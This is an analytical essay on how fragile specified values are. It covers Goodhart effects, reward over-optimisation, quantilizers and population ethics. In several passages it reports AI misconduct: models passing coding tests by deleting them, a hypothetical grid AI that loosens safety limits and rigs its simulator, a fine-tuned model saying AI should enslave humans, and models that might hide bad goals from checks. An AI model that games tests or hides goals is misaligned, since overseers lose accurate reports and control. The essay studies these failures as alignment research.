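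But Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A function whose output changes with the wording of the question is a poor thing to maximise, even if its answers are close to ours on average.

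Developers now also use long written documents to shape models' values. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new constitution for them in January 2026. It mostly explains what good judgment involves and why, and includes only a short list of absolute rules. This approach combines writing with learning. The document can use words like "honest" and "cruel" without defining them because a model trained on human writing, unlike the machine in Arbital's thought experiment, has already learned something of what they mean. In the constitution, Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, partly because training might give it bad values without anyone noticing, however well the document is written.

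One experiment suggests that models connect different kinds of good and bad behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class.

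If the model had stored each part of good behaviour separately, training it on bad code should have affected only the code it writes. Some people therefore read the result as a sign that models represent "good" as one connected concept. If so, developers could strengthen many values by training on a few, but a narrow mistake in training could also damage many values at once. Even a well-connected concept could still differ from ours in cases that nobody has tested.

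Models also sometimes understand a task but do something else. Programmers use automated tests to check whether code works, and a commenter on *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026* recalled that earlier models more often "passed" by deleting the tests. The commenter took the improvement as evidence that developers can shift a model's preferences from appearing to succeed towards actually succeeding.

Another commenter was unconvinced, because current models still often pursue apparent success, and nobody knows whether their preferences are about the world or only about the signals they receive. They also argued that Anthropic's checks for hidden bad goals rely partly on its models being unable to conceal them, so the checks become less reliable as the models improve. Fewer deleted tests are good news on either view, but they could also come from a model that had learned only to avoid getting caught.

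### Judging unfamiliar cases

Nearly all of this evidence concerns situations that people already know how to judge. Almost everyone agrees that the mother should get out of the burning building unhurt. Human writing is full of similar cases, but it contains far less about whether to shut down a happy digital mind after one task, or how to divide a galaxy.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, raised a related worry in the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. A machine that tries not to hurt people has to recognise them, even if technology has changed them radically. He also thought the same AI might be safe as a chatbot but dangerous as a robot, because a robot has many more ways to act on small differences between its values and ours. Another reader, Linch, thought the gap between handling values well in text and doing so elsewhere was probably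 not very large.

Powerful AI could also turn philosophical puzzles into practical decisions. One commenter expected the biggest problems to come from options that look enormously valuable under one answer to an exotic thought experiment and nearly worthless under another. One example is the choice between a billion very happy people and a trillion barely happy ones. A model can reproduce philosophers' views on this choice, but those views conflict, so predicting human judgments accurately doesn't settle what to do.

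To test whether models could go beyond what people had already worked out, Soares proposed training one only on text written up to 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the upcoming multimodal models to invent an indirect answer such as Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which roughly means doing what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. A model that did so would have recognized for itself why the right goal is so hard to specify directly.

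People's existing judgments may also be wrong. A machine that had learned Roman values perfectly would have approved of slavery and scored very well in any comparison with Roman opinion. A machine that learns from people today could preserve moral catastrophes they haven't noticed. One of Grace's readers thought this kind of ignorance was a bigger problem than complexity or fragility. If people don't know what they value in unfamiliar situations, developers can't specify it and machines can't simply copy it.

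A machine might not need to know the answers in advance. Another reader suggested that a machine that understood that people want to stay in control would ask them before doing anything drastic and irreversible. It would need to learn when to ask and how to explain the choice fairly, which is much less than learning everything people value. But the people it asked might never have thought about the question and would need time to work out an answer.

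## How much harm a small error in values does

Grace doubted that values slightly different from ours would make the future worthless. In the top-rated comment on her post, a reader pointed out that people were arguing about a distance without knowing how to measure it. Two outcomes can be close in human terms but far apart in a neural network's representation of the world. The reader thought value might not be very fragile if we measured distance in human concepts. But nobody knows how to write that measure into a machine, and value is fragile under many simple mathematical measures.

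How large a difference is depends heavily on how we measure it. A photograph of a woman might differ in only a few pixels from one of a lifelike wax model of her, but in nearly every pixel from one of her taken from behind. The wax model is the closer match by pixel count, but for anyone who cares about conscious beings, mistaking it for the woman is by far the worse error.

By one measure, small errors are provably harmless. Let r(x) be the true value of an outcome x and r̂(x) the value that a machine assigns to it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than ε for any outcome at all. The machine picks x̂, the outcome it rates highest, but the best outcome is really x*. Then

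r(x̂) ≥ r̂(x̂) − ε ≥ r̂(x*) − ε ≥ r(x*) − 2ε.

The middle step holds because the machine rated x̂ at least as highly as x*. If values run from 0 to 1 and no rating is off by more than 0.01, even an extremely powerful machine will choose an outcome whose value is within 0.02 of the best possible.

Nobody can check every outcome. Developers can use tests to estimate the average error, but an average error of 0.01 is compatible with a completely wrong rating for one outcome in a hundred. A machine that searches for the highest-rated outcome is likely to find one that it overrates.

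An error can also be small compared with the best moments of a life but large compared with an average day. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy can cause severe misalignment if it even slightly rewards something useful only as a means. Suppose a woman's holiday is worth 100, lasts one day, and takes 99 days to save for. If she keeps taking holidays, she averages 1 a day. Now suppose a machine managing her money also counts 5 for every day on which she has the full price of a holiday in the bank. It can score 5 a day by never letting her spend the money, so she gets no holidays. The guarantee above still holds, but it only limits her loss to 10 a day, which is more than the 1 a day she had.

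### How an agent uses flawed values

A later review of Grace's post and its comments argues that the participants were talking past one another. It defines fragility as how much the worth of the future changes when we change the values of those who steer it. That depends on how they act on their values. A superintelligence that maximises a flawed goal may do much more harm than one that pursues the same goal mildly. The surrounding society matters too. If recommendation algorithms had arrived in a society that already managed such technology well, people might have given less of their attention to social media, and flaws in the algorithms would have mattered less.

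So someone who expects a single AI to take over and maximise its goal will call value fragile, while someone who expects gradual change with decent incentives will say it isn't. They can disagree even if they agree about what is valuable and how far the AI's values are from ours. The reviewer suggested asking which errors are disastrous for a given kind of agent, which kinds of agent tolerate errors best, and which kinds people will build.

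The commenter who had raised the problem of distance preferred to leave out the details of the agent. A claim about fragility is useful because people can work it out once and apply it to many scenarios, each with its own measure of distance. If one AI takes over, two outcomes are close when they are similar under that AI's concepts. In an economy of AI-run companies, two outcomes might be close when they are equally profitable.

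The two then settled on a more exact question: of all the worlds an agent could reach, how good by the true values is the one that scores highest on the flawed values? The commenter roughly sketched a possible answer. Some changes to the best possible world would hardly matter and others would ruin it, much as repainting a house hardly affects the people inside but removing its oxygen kills them. If circumstances allow only the harmless changes, an agent with flawed values can't do much damage.

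This version of the question is clear, but it assumes that the agent chooses the world with the highest score. An agent that settles for a fairly high score may do far less harm with the same values, so the reviewer was right that we also need to know how hard the agent searches.

### Leaving a value out and getting its weight wrong

To compare the omissions in Yudkowsky's examples with the slightly wrong proportions that Grace expected, suppose an agent divides ten units of resources between two goods. Let the true value of the result be ln a + ln b, where a and b are the amounts of each good. Doubling the amount of either good always adds the same value, so the first few units of each matter most. An agent that weights the two logarithms differently will divide the resources in proportion to those weights.

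| What the agent cares about | Units of a and b | Value if it is ln a + ln b | Value if it is a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both equally | 5 and 5 | 3.22 | 10 |
| b a fifth less than a | 5.56 and 4.44 | 3.21 | 10 |
| a more than twice as much as b | 7 and 3 | 3.04 | 10 |
| Only a, with b pushed down to 0.001 | 9.999 and 0.001 | −4.6 | 10 |

An agent that cares more than twice as much about a as about b loses 0.17, while one that ignores b loses 7.8, about 45 times as much. Small errors in the weights do little harm because the loss grows roughly with the square of the error. If the agent gives a weight of 0.5 + e to a and 0.5 − e to b, it loses −ln(1 − 4e²), which is about 4e² when e is small. Halving a small error therefore removes about three-quarters of the loss.

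Leaving a value out is an extreme case of giving it the wrong weight. An agent that gave b a weight of 1 in 10,000 would also end up with 0.001 units of it. But a learning system would do that much harm only if it got the weight extremely wrong, which supports Grace's view that her kind of error is milder.

The product a × b ranks the four divisions in the same order as the logarithm. By this measure, the 7–3 split keeps 84% of the best value, while nearly eliminating b keeps only 0.04%. The large loss therefore doesn't depend on the logarithm falling without limit as b approaches zero, since the product never falls below zero.

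### When an incomplete goal is certain to do harm

An agent can ignore something without destroying it, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which ignoring it always ends badly. In the paper's model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources mean that they can't all be high at once. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of these features. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise its score on the proxy. It stops when it reaches the highest possible score, or continues forever if there isn't one.

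If the world reaches a stable state, every feature that the proxy leaves out will be at its lowest possible level. As long as one of them is above its minimum, the robot can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes.

This may be harmless, as it is when value is a + b, but the main theorem gives a condition under which it isn't. The condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of feasible worlds at least as good as u is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually makes the person arbitrarily badly off, provided that a feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. If it fails, some incomplete proxy avoids this result. One way to meet the condition is for each feature to contribute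 to utility separately, with each further unit of resources spent on a feature adding less than the one before.

Grace and Barnett could object to the assumption that the proxy is incomplete, since the theorem doesn't cover a proxy that includes everything with some of the weights wrong.

A liberal could object to the theorem's assumption about resources. If the law guarantees everyone a minimum of food, freedom and safety, an agent can't take those resources for other purposes, even if it wants to. Abundance alone isn't enough, because an agent that always wants more will use the extra resources too.

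The harm depends greatly on how low the neglected features can fall. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the designers of a website that recommends content care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community, but they set the algorithm to maximize only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, so the best possible total is 20, with five of each. Total value rises at first and then falls below where it started. But if no feature can fall below zero, an algorithm that ignores diversity and wellbeing, half of what matters, still ends up with 14.1, or 71% of the maximum.

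Grace and Yudkowsky disagree most clearly about the assumption of unlimited optimisation. She expects people to keep correcting AI systems, whereas the maker of titanium cubes that he and Soares describe would have no reason to stop early. Yudkowsky and Soares might object to a different assumption in the model, that the robot faithfully adopts the goal it receives, because they think instilling any chosen goal is the hard part.

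Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to forbid the robot from changing anything that isn't included in its goal. In the example with logarithms, suppose the world starts with 2 units of a, 4 of b and 4 unused, and the proxy includes only a. A robot that has to leave b alone can raise a to 6, which increases the value from 2.08 to 3.18. In practice this is hard, because the robot has to avoid affecting a long list of things that nobody has written down.

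The other remedy is to keep changing the goal. If the robot might sacrifice a great deal of one thing for a tiny gain in another, the only safe policy is to switch it off immediately. But if it never wastes resources, the person can tell it to work on whichever features are the ones where a small increase would currently add the most value. Starting from 8 units of a and 2 of b, the person would ask for more b and stop the robot when there were 5 of each. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere with their ability to change its goal. Together, the two remedies can lead to the best possible state in this model.

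### Measures that fail at the extremes

A proxy that takes everything into account can still go wrong in unusual cases. The general problem is called Goodhart's law, after a remark by Charles Goodhart about monetary economics. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it this way: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." An extremal Goodhart effect occurs when a proxy tracks value in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. For example, people who sleep for eight hours may generally feel better than those who sleep for five, but someone who tried to sleep as long as possible would end up in a coma.

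*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical AI that maintains the software for a power grid. Its developers score it on the number of outages and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. Better code would prevent some outages, but most are protective shutdowns, so the AI can prevent more by loosening the safety limits that trigger them. It does so, then changes the simulator so that the code still passes. The AI scores very well but has created a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

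The damage from such errors depends on how common very large errors are. Suppose an option's score is its true value plus an independent error. If both follow bell curves centered on zero with the same spread, an option that scores 10 has an expected true value of 5, and one that scores 20 has an expected true value of 10. Choosing options with higher scores therefore keeps raising the expected true value, but by only half as much as the score rises.

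If the errors have heavy tails, extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. The highest scores then usually come from one enormous error, and the options that get them are no better than average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves versions of both results. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, and there is no upper limit on how good an option can be, true value can grow without limit as optimisation increases. If the errors' tails are heavy enough compared with those of true value, the gain from selecting ever higher scores eventually disappears.

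Sometimes it is worse than that. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) shows that among the options that score highest on a proxy, a higher score can be a sign of lower value. It also estimates how selective we can safely be when using a proxy to choose. Suppose a proxy has a correlation of 0.99 with the true goal across all options. If the errors follow a bell curve, the proxy remains a useful guide until we are choosing about one option in 50 billion. If the errors have thick enough tails, being any stricter than the top 14% could be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that limit is about the top half.

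So a proxy that agrees with us almost perfectly on ordinary cases may be safe for a very powerful agent to optimise or unsafe for a fairly weak one, and we can't tell which from the correlation alone. GPT-3.5's close agreement with people's moral ratings is therefore little evidence about the rare errors a powerful agent might find.

Light tails don't fully protect against this either, because errors may depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the proxy rates excellent options correctly and makes errors only about mediocre ones. These errors cancel out on average, but they are large enough that the highest scores go almost entirely to overrated mediocre options. An agent therefore ends up with something mediocre however hard it searches. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) develops a more general account that doesn't assume errors are independent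 of the true value.

### Choosing well without searching for the best

An agent might avoid the worst errors by not looking for the highest score. The AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed such agents, called quantilizers, in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a trusted source of options, such as the plans a sensible person might suggest. It ranks the options by the proxy, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one of those at random.

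Suppose there are 1,000 plans. The proxy correctly rates 999 of them, whose values are spread evenly from 0 to 100. It mistakenly gives the remaining plan the highest rating, but that plan's true value is −1,000.

| How the agent chooses | Chance of the bad plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all the plans | 0.1% | 49 |
| At random from the top half | 0.2% | 73 |
| At random from the top 10% | 1% | 84 |
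| At random from the top 1% | 10% | −10 |
| The plan with the highest rating | 100% | −1,000 |

Every agent in this table uses the same flawed ratings, but the results range from very good to disastrous. Choosing from the top 10% works well because it excludes most of the poor plans, and the agent is still unlikely to pick the bad one.

Restricting the choice to the top share q of plans multiplies the probability of any particular plan by at most 1/q. If plans from the trusted source do harm h on average, the quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most h/q, even if nobody knows where the proxy is wrong. In the example, h is 1, so choosing from the top 10% keeps the expected harm to at most 10.

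In exchange, a quantilizer gives up most of what a powerful search could find. If it chooses from the top 10% of plans that doctors might suggest, it's unlikely to find a cure for cancer that almost no doctor would think of. Making q smaller allows better plans but weakens the protection. The trusted source also has to be very safe if the worst plans are bad enough. If one plan in a thousand would kill everyone, choosing from the top 10% could raise the chance of picking such a plan to 1%. That is unacceptable, and an agent that made a hundred choices at that risk would probably pick such a plan at least once.

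Marklund and colleagues make a more general case for limiting how hard an agent searches. They consider a highly capable agent that cares only about outcomes and whose goal never changes, and ask how much information about human preferences the goal must contain to be safe. They find that

bits needed ≥ D / p,

where p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, taking the most achievable outcome. D grows as good outcomes become rarer. Dividing by p matters because a safe outcome is no use if the agent can't reach it, so the goal has to identify many alternatives.

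This bound depends heavily on the numbers assumed. Suppose an agent pursuing a random goal scores about 0.01, anything below 0.5 counts as catastrophic, and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, so the bound is 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, about as much as the text of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind, because they think identifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes.

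The proof also assumes that learning about one outcome tells the agent nothing about the others. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Anyone who expects machines to learn values from examples will reject this restriction, because that method relies on applying what people say about familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't fully dealt with generalisation, though they doubt it would solve the problem.

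Their other main result, which they call "Goldilocks' Law", is more hopeful. Under mild conditions, however little information people provide, there is some proxy and some limited degree of optimisation with which an agent does better than one that knows nothing about its goal or surroundings. This shows that a moderate amount of optimisation can help, but not how large the benefit is or how to find the right amount.

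### Experiments with over-optimised reward models

Developers face a small version of this problem when they train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they will prefer. Developers then use the reward model as a proxy for what people want, training the language model to give answers that score highly.

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens when this training goes too far. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people and trained other reward models, called proxies, to imitate its judgments. They then optimised a language model against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. They measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point using KL divergence, which is zero if its behaviour hasn't changed and grows as its answers become less like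 the original ones. The gold score first rose in proportion to the square root of this divergence, then levelled off or fell. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the gap between the proxy's score and the gold score as a measure of how much the language model exploits quirks of the proxy instead of doing what its developers intended.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that later studies found the same pattern when developers train a model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. It sometimes appears before the model has seen all the data once. The survey also describes work by Wolf and colleagues on repeatedly retraining the reward model with new feedback, which is similar to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of updating the goal. Retraining slowed over-optimisation, but each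 round helped less than the one before.

Using larger models has mixed effects on over-optimisation. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), larger proxy reward models led to higher gold scores, and in training without a separate reward model, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. But the paper also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit flaws in their rewards. The effect of AI progress on over-optimisation may therefore depend on whether the proxies improve faster than the systems that optimise them.

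Kwa and colleagues checked whether real reward models have the heavy tails that would make optimisation useless. They looked at the scores that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts, and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and the search found nothing extreme enough to cause a catastrophic Goodhart effect. Gao and colleagues had nevertheless seen performance decline, so Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in reward models are not independent of true value. For example, a feature that makes an answer worse might also raise its score.

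Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained much smaller proxies on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K}).

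This formula fitted their results closely. It implies that the distance developers let a model move from its starting point should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of feedback. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles that logarithm, which raises the achievable improvement by only about 41%. Better feedback makes more optimisation worthwhile, but a very powerful optimiser could easily go beyond what any realistic amount of feedback supports.

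In all these experiments, optimising too far made the answers worse, though still of some value, and stopping earlier would have avoided the decline. But the researchers could see where the decline began because they could check the answers against the gold model. Developers have no such model of human values, and people's own ratings are least reliable for the strange outcomes that a powerful optimiser is most likely to find.

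## How value grows with resources

A civilisation could value exactly the right things and still miss most of the value it could have achieved, because it used only a small part of the universe. How much it would lose depends on whether twice the resources can produce twice the value. Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by asking whether value has an upper limit, whether that limit applies to the whole universe or only to what humanity adds to it, and whether good and bad things are summed together or separately. Only one combination of answers gives an easygoing view, and they think that view has serious problems.

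MacAskill and Moorhouse set aside two kinds of view. On the first, value grows faster than resources, so it could be worth accepting a high risk of extinction to settle space slightly sooner. They call this "ultra-fanatical". On the second, value grows more and more slowly but without limit, so it has most of the problems of both linear and bounded views.

### Twice the resources, twice the value

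On a linear view, each large region of space and time adds to the total value independently of what happens elsewhere. Total utilitarianism is the standard example, since adding a second planet of equally happy people doubles the total value. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would therefore achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, assuming nobody else would have put the other galaxies to very good use.

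Filling every galaxy isn't enough for a mostly great future either. Suppose a civilisation uses a share s of the resources it could reach, and each unit yields on average a fraction e of what it would yield in the best feasible future. If the best feasible future uses everything, the civilisation achieves roughly s × e of that future's value. Using 90% of the resources at 60% of the best yield gives 0.54, which is barely mostly great, while using 70% at 70% gives 0.49, which falls just short.

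So much depends on how many ways of using resources come close to the best. On a linear view, there should be some arrangement of matter that produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best civilisation would make as many copies of it as possible. It might be a planet that lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Anyone who thinks that near-copies of a good experience add less and less value, as in MacAskill's saturation view, will reject this step. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best arrangement probably yields far more value than almost any other, so the distribution of value per unit has a fat tail, like the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier.

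A moderately fat tail is enough to make the target narrow. Suppose every likely future uses all the resources, but their yields follow a lognormal distribution, as personal wealth roughly does. If a future at the 99.99th percentile yields 2.5 times as much as the median future, about 17% of futures are mostly great. If it yields 6.4 times as much, only 1% are, and if it yields 41 times as much, about 0.1% are. On these assumptions, linear views are fussy if the best feasible use of resources is more than about six times as good as a typical one.

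### Evidence for the fat tail

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city size, the popularity of creative works and citations of scientific papers all have fat-tailed distributions. These are weak analogies, because each involves feedback. People move to cities where many others already live, and researchers find papers through other papers that cite them. A happy life doesn't become happier because someone has already had one like it. They also mention the cost-effectiveness of health programmes, which is a closer comparison because it concerns benefit per dollar. But a very advanced civilisation might be better than today's governments at abandoning its worst programmes.

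They add that the vast majority of possible uses of resources are worth essentially nothing. This is surely true, since most arrangements of matter are rubble, but people don't choose arrangements at random. The important question is how much the uses that civilisations are likely to choose differ in value.

Testimony about extraordinary experiences is more relevant. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a person might give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt before epileptic seizures. If "a few seconds" means five, the ratio is about 60 million to one. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men of exaggerating, and doubt that either would have made the trade. Still, each man's brain produced both ecstatic and ordinary moments, presumably without using vastly more energy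 for the ecstatic ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that minds more complex than Russell's might be capable of much better experiences.

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, tried to measure such differences. Their hypothesis is that the most intense pleasures and pains people can feel are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they surveyed people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 97 responses after removing 13 that seemed to come from bots or weren't serious. They asked each person how many times more intense their most intense pleasure was than their second most intense, and asked the same about pain. The median answer was 2 for both. They left the few answers of 100 or more out of the main analysis, because those people may have just meant "much more".

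When the same people rated their pleasures on a scale from 0 to 10, the median was 9.6 for the most intense and 8.5 for the second most intense, a ratio of only about 1.1. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people run out of room near the top of such scales, but they acknowledge that people may also exaggerate when asked for a ratio. In simulations, a lognormal distribution of experiences matched the answers better than a bell curve did. However, the researchers first rescaled all the ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the match is evidence about the shape of the distribution, not the size of the differences.

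The survey also measured how intense people remembered their experiences being, which isn't the same as value per unit of resources. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss one argument against the hypothesis, that feelings use energy and so evolution should have made them only as strong as they needed to be. They reply that many separate influences on a feeling may occasionally coincide, which requires a large capacity that people rarely use. But if an experience ten times as intense needs ten times the energy, the intensity of experiences could have a very fat tail even though each unit of energy produced the same amount of pleasure.

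Moorhouse and MacAskill think their argument survives uncertainty about all this, because if we are unsure whether the distribution has a fat tail, the distribution we should expect has one. The mathematics is correct, since mixing a fat-tailed distribution with a thin-tailed one gives a fat-tailed result. But someone who is 90% confident that all likely uses of resources are about equally good should still be 90% confident that the target is broad in this respect. Her uncertainty does show that much of the value at stake may depend on the 10% chance that she is wrong.

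Even for a total utilitarian, extra resources might be worth less and less in practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a civilisation that tries to create infinite value. It would try the most promising methods first, so further resources would raise its chance of success by less and less. They argue that a good future would still be a narrow target, because almost no civilisation would pursue infinite value by accident.

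### A ceiling on the value of the universe

On a linear view, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this absurd. Common-sense utopia occupies one solar system, and the affectable universe contains about 10²² stars, so common-sense utopia is worth at most about 10⁻²² of a best feasible future, and the gamble is better by a factor of roughly 10¹⁷. Even if nobody should take the gamble, the judgement that it is better seems fanatical.

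A ceiling on value avoids this result. The most natural ceiling applies to the whole universe, including any distant civilisations that humanity will never meet. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that, on such a view, value would grow almost linearly with humanity's resources. If the universe already contains an enormous amount of value, humanity can only add a tiny fraction to it, and any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch.

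Suppose the value of a universe containing x units of good things is x / (1 + x), the formula used earlier for people's wants, and humanity could add either 1 unit or 10. If the universe is otherwise empty, adding 1 unit is worth 55% as much as adding 10. The figure falls to 17.5% if there are 10 units elsewhere, and to 10.1% if there are 1,000, close to the 10% that a linear view gives.

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas 2020) proves similar results for several theories. Average utilitarianism, for example, holds that a population's value is its average wellbeing. Suppose ten billion people each have a wellbeing of 1. On this theory, raising everyone to 2 is better than creating any number of new people at 1.5. But there may be a background population that our choices don't affect, such as animals that lived in the past or beings on other planets. If their average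 wellbeing is 0 and there are more than about 3.4 billion of them, then by Tarsney and Thomas's formula, creating a trillion people at 1.5 becomes the better option.

With a large enough background population, average utilitarianism agrees with a critical-level view whose critical level is that population's average wellbeing. If that average were above 1.5 in this example, creating the trillion people would make the universe worse on both views.

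Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for variable-value views, on which extra people add less and less value as the population grows. But they can't say in general how large the background has to be, because that depends on how quickly the value of extra people declines. Not every theory becomes linear, either. One theory that gives geometrically less weight to better-off people instead approaches absolute priority for the worst off when the background is large. This doesn't help the easygoing liberal, because on the view it approaches, adding one person slightly below the critical level makes the world worse, no matter how many very happy people are added too.

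The argument for near-linearity also requires great confidence that others exist. Under the formula above, humanity could add up to 1 if it is alone, but only about 0.001 if there are 1,000 units of value elsewhere. Even if the chance that humanity is alone is only 10%, that case accounts for over 99% of the value humanity could add in expectation. In that case the ceiling is within reach, so extra resources soon add very little. A view that caps the universe's total value may therefore be further from linear than Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest, unless we can be nearly certain that there is a lot of value elsewhere.

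### A ceiling on what humanity adds

Putting the ceiling on humanity's own contribution keeps the view from depending on aliens. This fits how most people judge common-sense utopia, since few would change their minds about it if they learned that a distant galaxy was inhabited. The ceiling has to be low enough for a civilisation to get close to it. If it is extremely high, value again grows almost linearly with resources over the range humanity can reach.

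Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such views violate stochastic dominance. One prospect dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some of them. Suppose aliens are equally likely to produce 0 or 1 unit of value, and we can choose between two plans.

| | Aliens produce 0 | Aliens produce 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: humanity adds | 2 | 2 |
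| Total in the universe under A | 2 | 3 |
| Plan B: humanity adds | 3 | 1.1 |
| Total in the universe under B | 3 | 2.1 |

Plan A gives the universe an even chance of 2 or 3 units, and plan B gives it an even chance of 2.1 or 3, so B dominates. But if we apply x / (1 + x) only to what humanity adds, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.64. With this ceiling, a steady contribution from humanity can score higher than a less steady one that would be better for the universe.

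### One sum or two

The view also needs a rule for combining good things with bad ones. Joint aggregation, as Moorhouse and MacAskill call it, subtracts the bad from the good and applies the ceiling to the result. Separate aggregation applies a limit to each total and then adds the results. *How hard to achieve is eutopia* writes these as f(g − b) and f(g) + h(b), where g and b are the amounts of good and bad.

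In the table below, f(x) is x / (1 + x), mirrored for negative amounts. One unit of good is the amount in a common-sense utopia around one star, so one such utopia alone has half the upper limit of value.

| Good and bad things | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 good, 0 bad | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10 good, 1 bad | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| 9,900 good, 100 bad | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| 10²² good, 1 bad | 1.00 | 0.50 |
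| 1,000,010 good, 1,000,000 bad | 0.91 | 0.00 |

With separate aggregation, the value from good things almost reaches its upper limit after a few dozen units, so a larger civilisation gains almost nothing from more of them. Its bad things still count in full until they approach their own limit. If 1% of what a civilisation produces is bad, it scores 0.82 when it produces 10 units, 0.49 at 100 and 0.01 at 10,000. A civilisation that filled all 10²² stars would drop to about 0.5 if one star system went badly. One part in 10²² of the world's wealth, which MacAskill and Moorhouse put at $400 trillion, is about four millionths of a cent.

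Many people also think that the worst futures are much worse than the best ones are good, or that there is no limit to how bad things can get. On these views, it takes even fewer bad things to spoil the future. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that separate aggregation is fussy, because hardly any civilisation would contain so few bad things.

But this conclusion depends on civilisations becoming very large. A common-sense utopia that stayed around a few stars and had very little suffering would still be mostly great, since a small civilisation can have few bad things without being nearly perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill think widespread settlement is likely. Someone who expects most civilisations to stay small could accept separate aggregation and still think a good future is a broad target.

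Under joint aggregation, bad things lower the score far less. In the third row of the table, the civilisation produces a hundred units of bad things and still scores almost 1, because the good things outweigh them. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this view is probably easygoing.

### The case against the easygoing view

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main objection to joint aggregation is scale tipping, which the last row of the table illustrates. The universe contains a million units of horror and slightly more than a million units of good, and scores 0.91. With ten fewer units of good, it would have scored 0, the same as extinction, and with twenty fewer, −0.91. Losing about one part in 50,000 of the good therefore turns a near-best future into a terrible one. They find it hard to believe that such a small change could matter so much.

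The view also has a problem with very bad futures. Suppose there is a limit to how bad things can get, and the world contains a thousand units of bad things and nothing good, which scores −0.999. It would then be worth taking a gamble with an even chance of cancelling all the bad or adding a trillion times as much, because the world's value could hardly fall any further. Separate aggregation with such a limit has a similar problem, since adding a hundredth of a unit of good would improve this world no matter how much extra suffering came with it.

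If there is no limit on how bad the future can be, extinction can look better than survival. For a view of this kind, Moorhouse and MacAskill give illustrative scores of 1 to the best feasible future and −10,000 to the worst. If those were the only two possibilities, extinction would be better whenever the chance of the worst exceeded about 0.01%. They note one exception, which is that aliens might settle the same region after humanity died out and be even more likely to do something terrible with it.

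A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia* proposed keeping the ceiling but avoiding scale tipping by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off. A universe split almost evenly between happy and miserable lives would then score close to zero, and a few more happy lives would barely change the score. MacAskill replied that the philosopher Yew-Kwang Ng had already proposed a similar view. MacAskill granted that it avoids scale tipping, but pointed out that the ceiling would still have to apply only to humanity's contribution, and that near-term extinction would probably look very good in expectation. The reader, who mostly favours linear views, agreed that these were important weaknesses.

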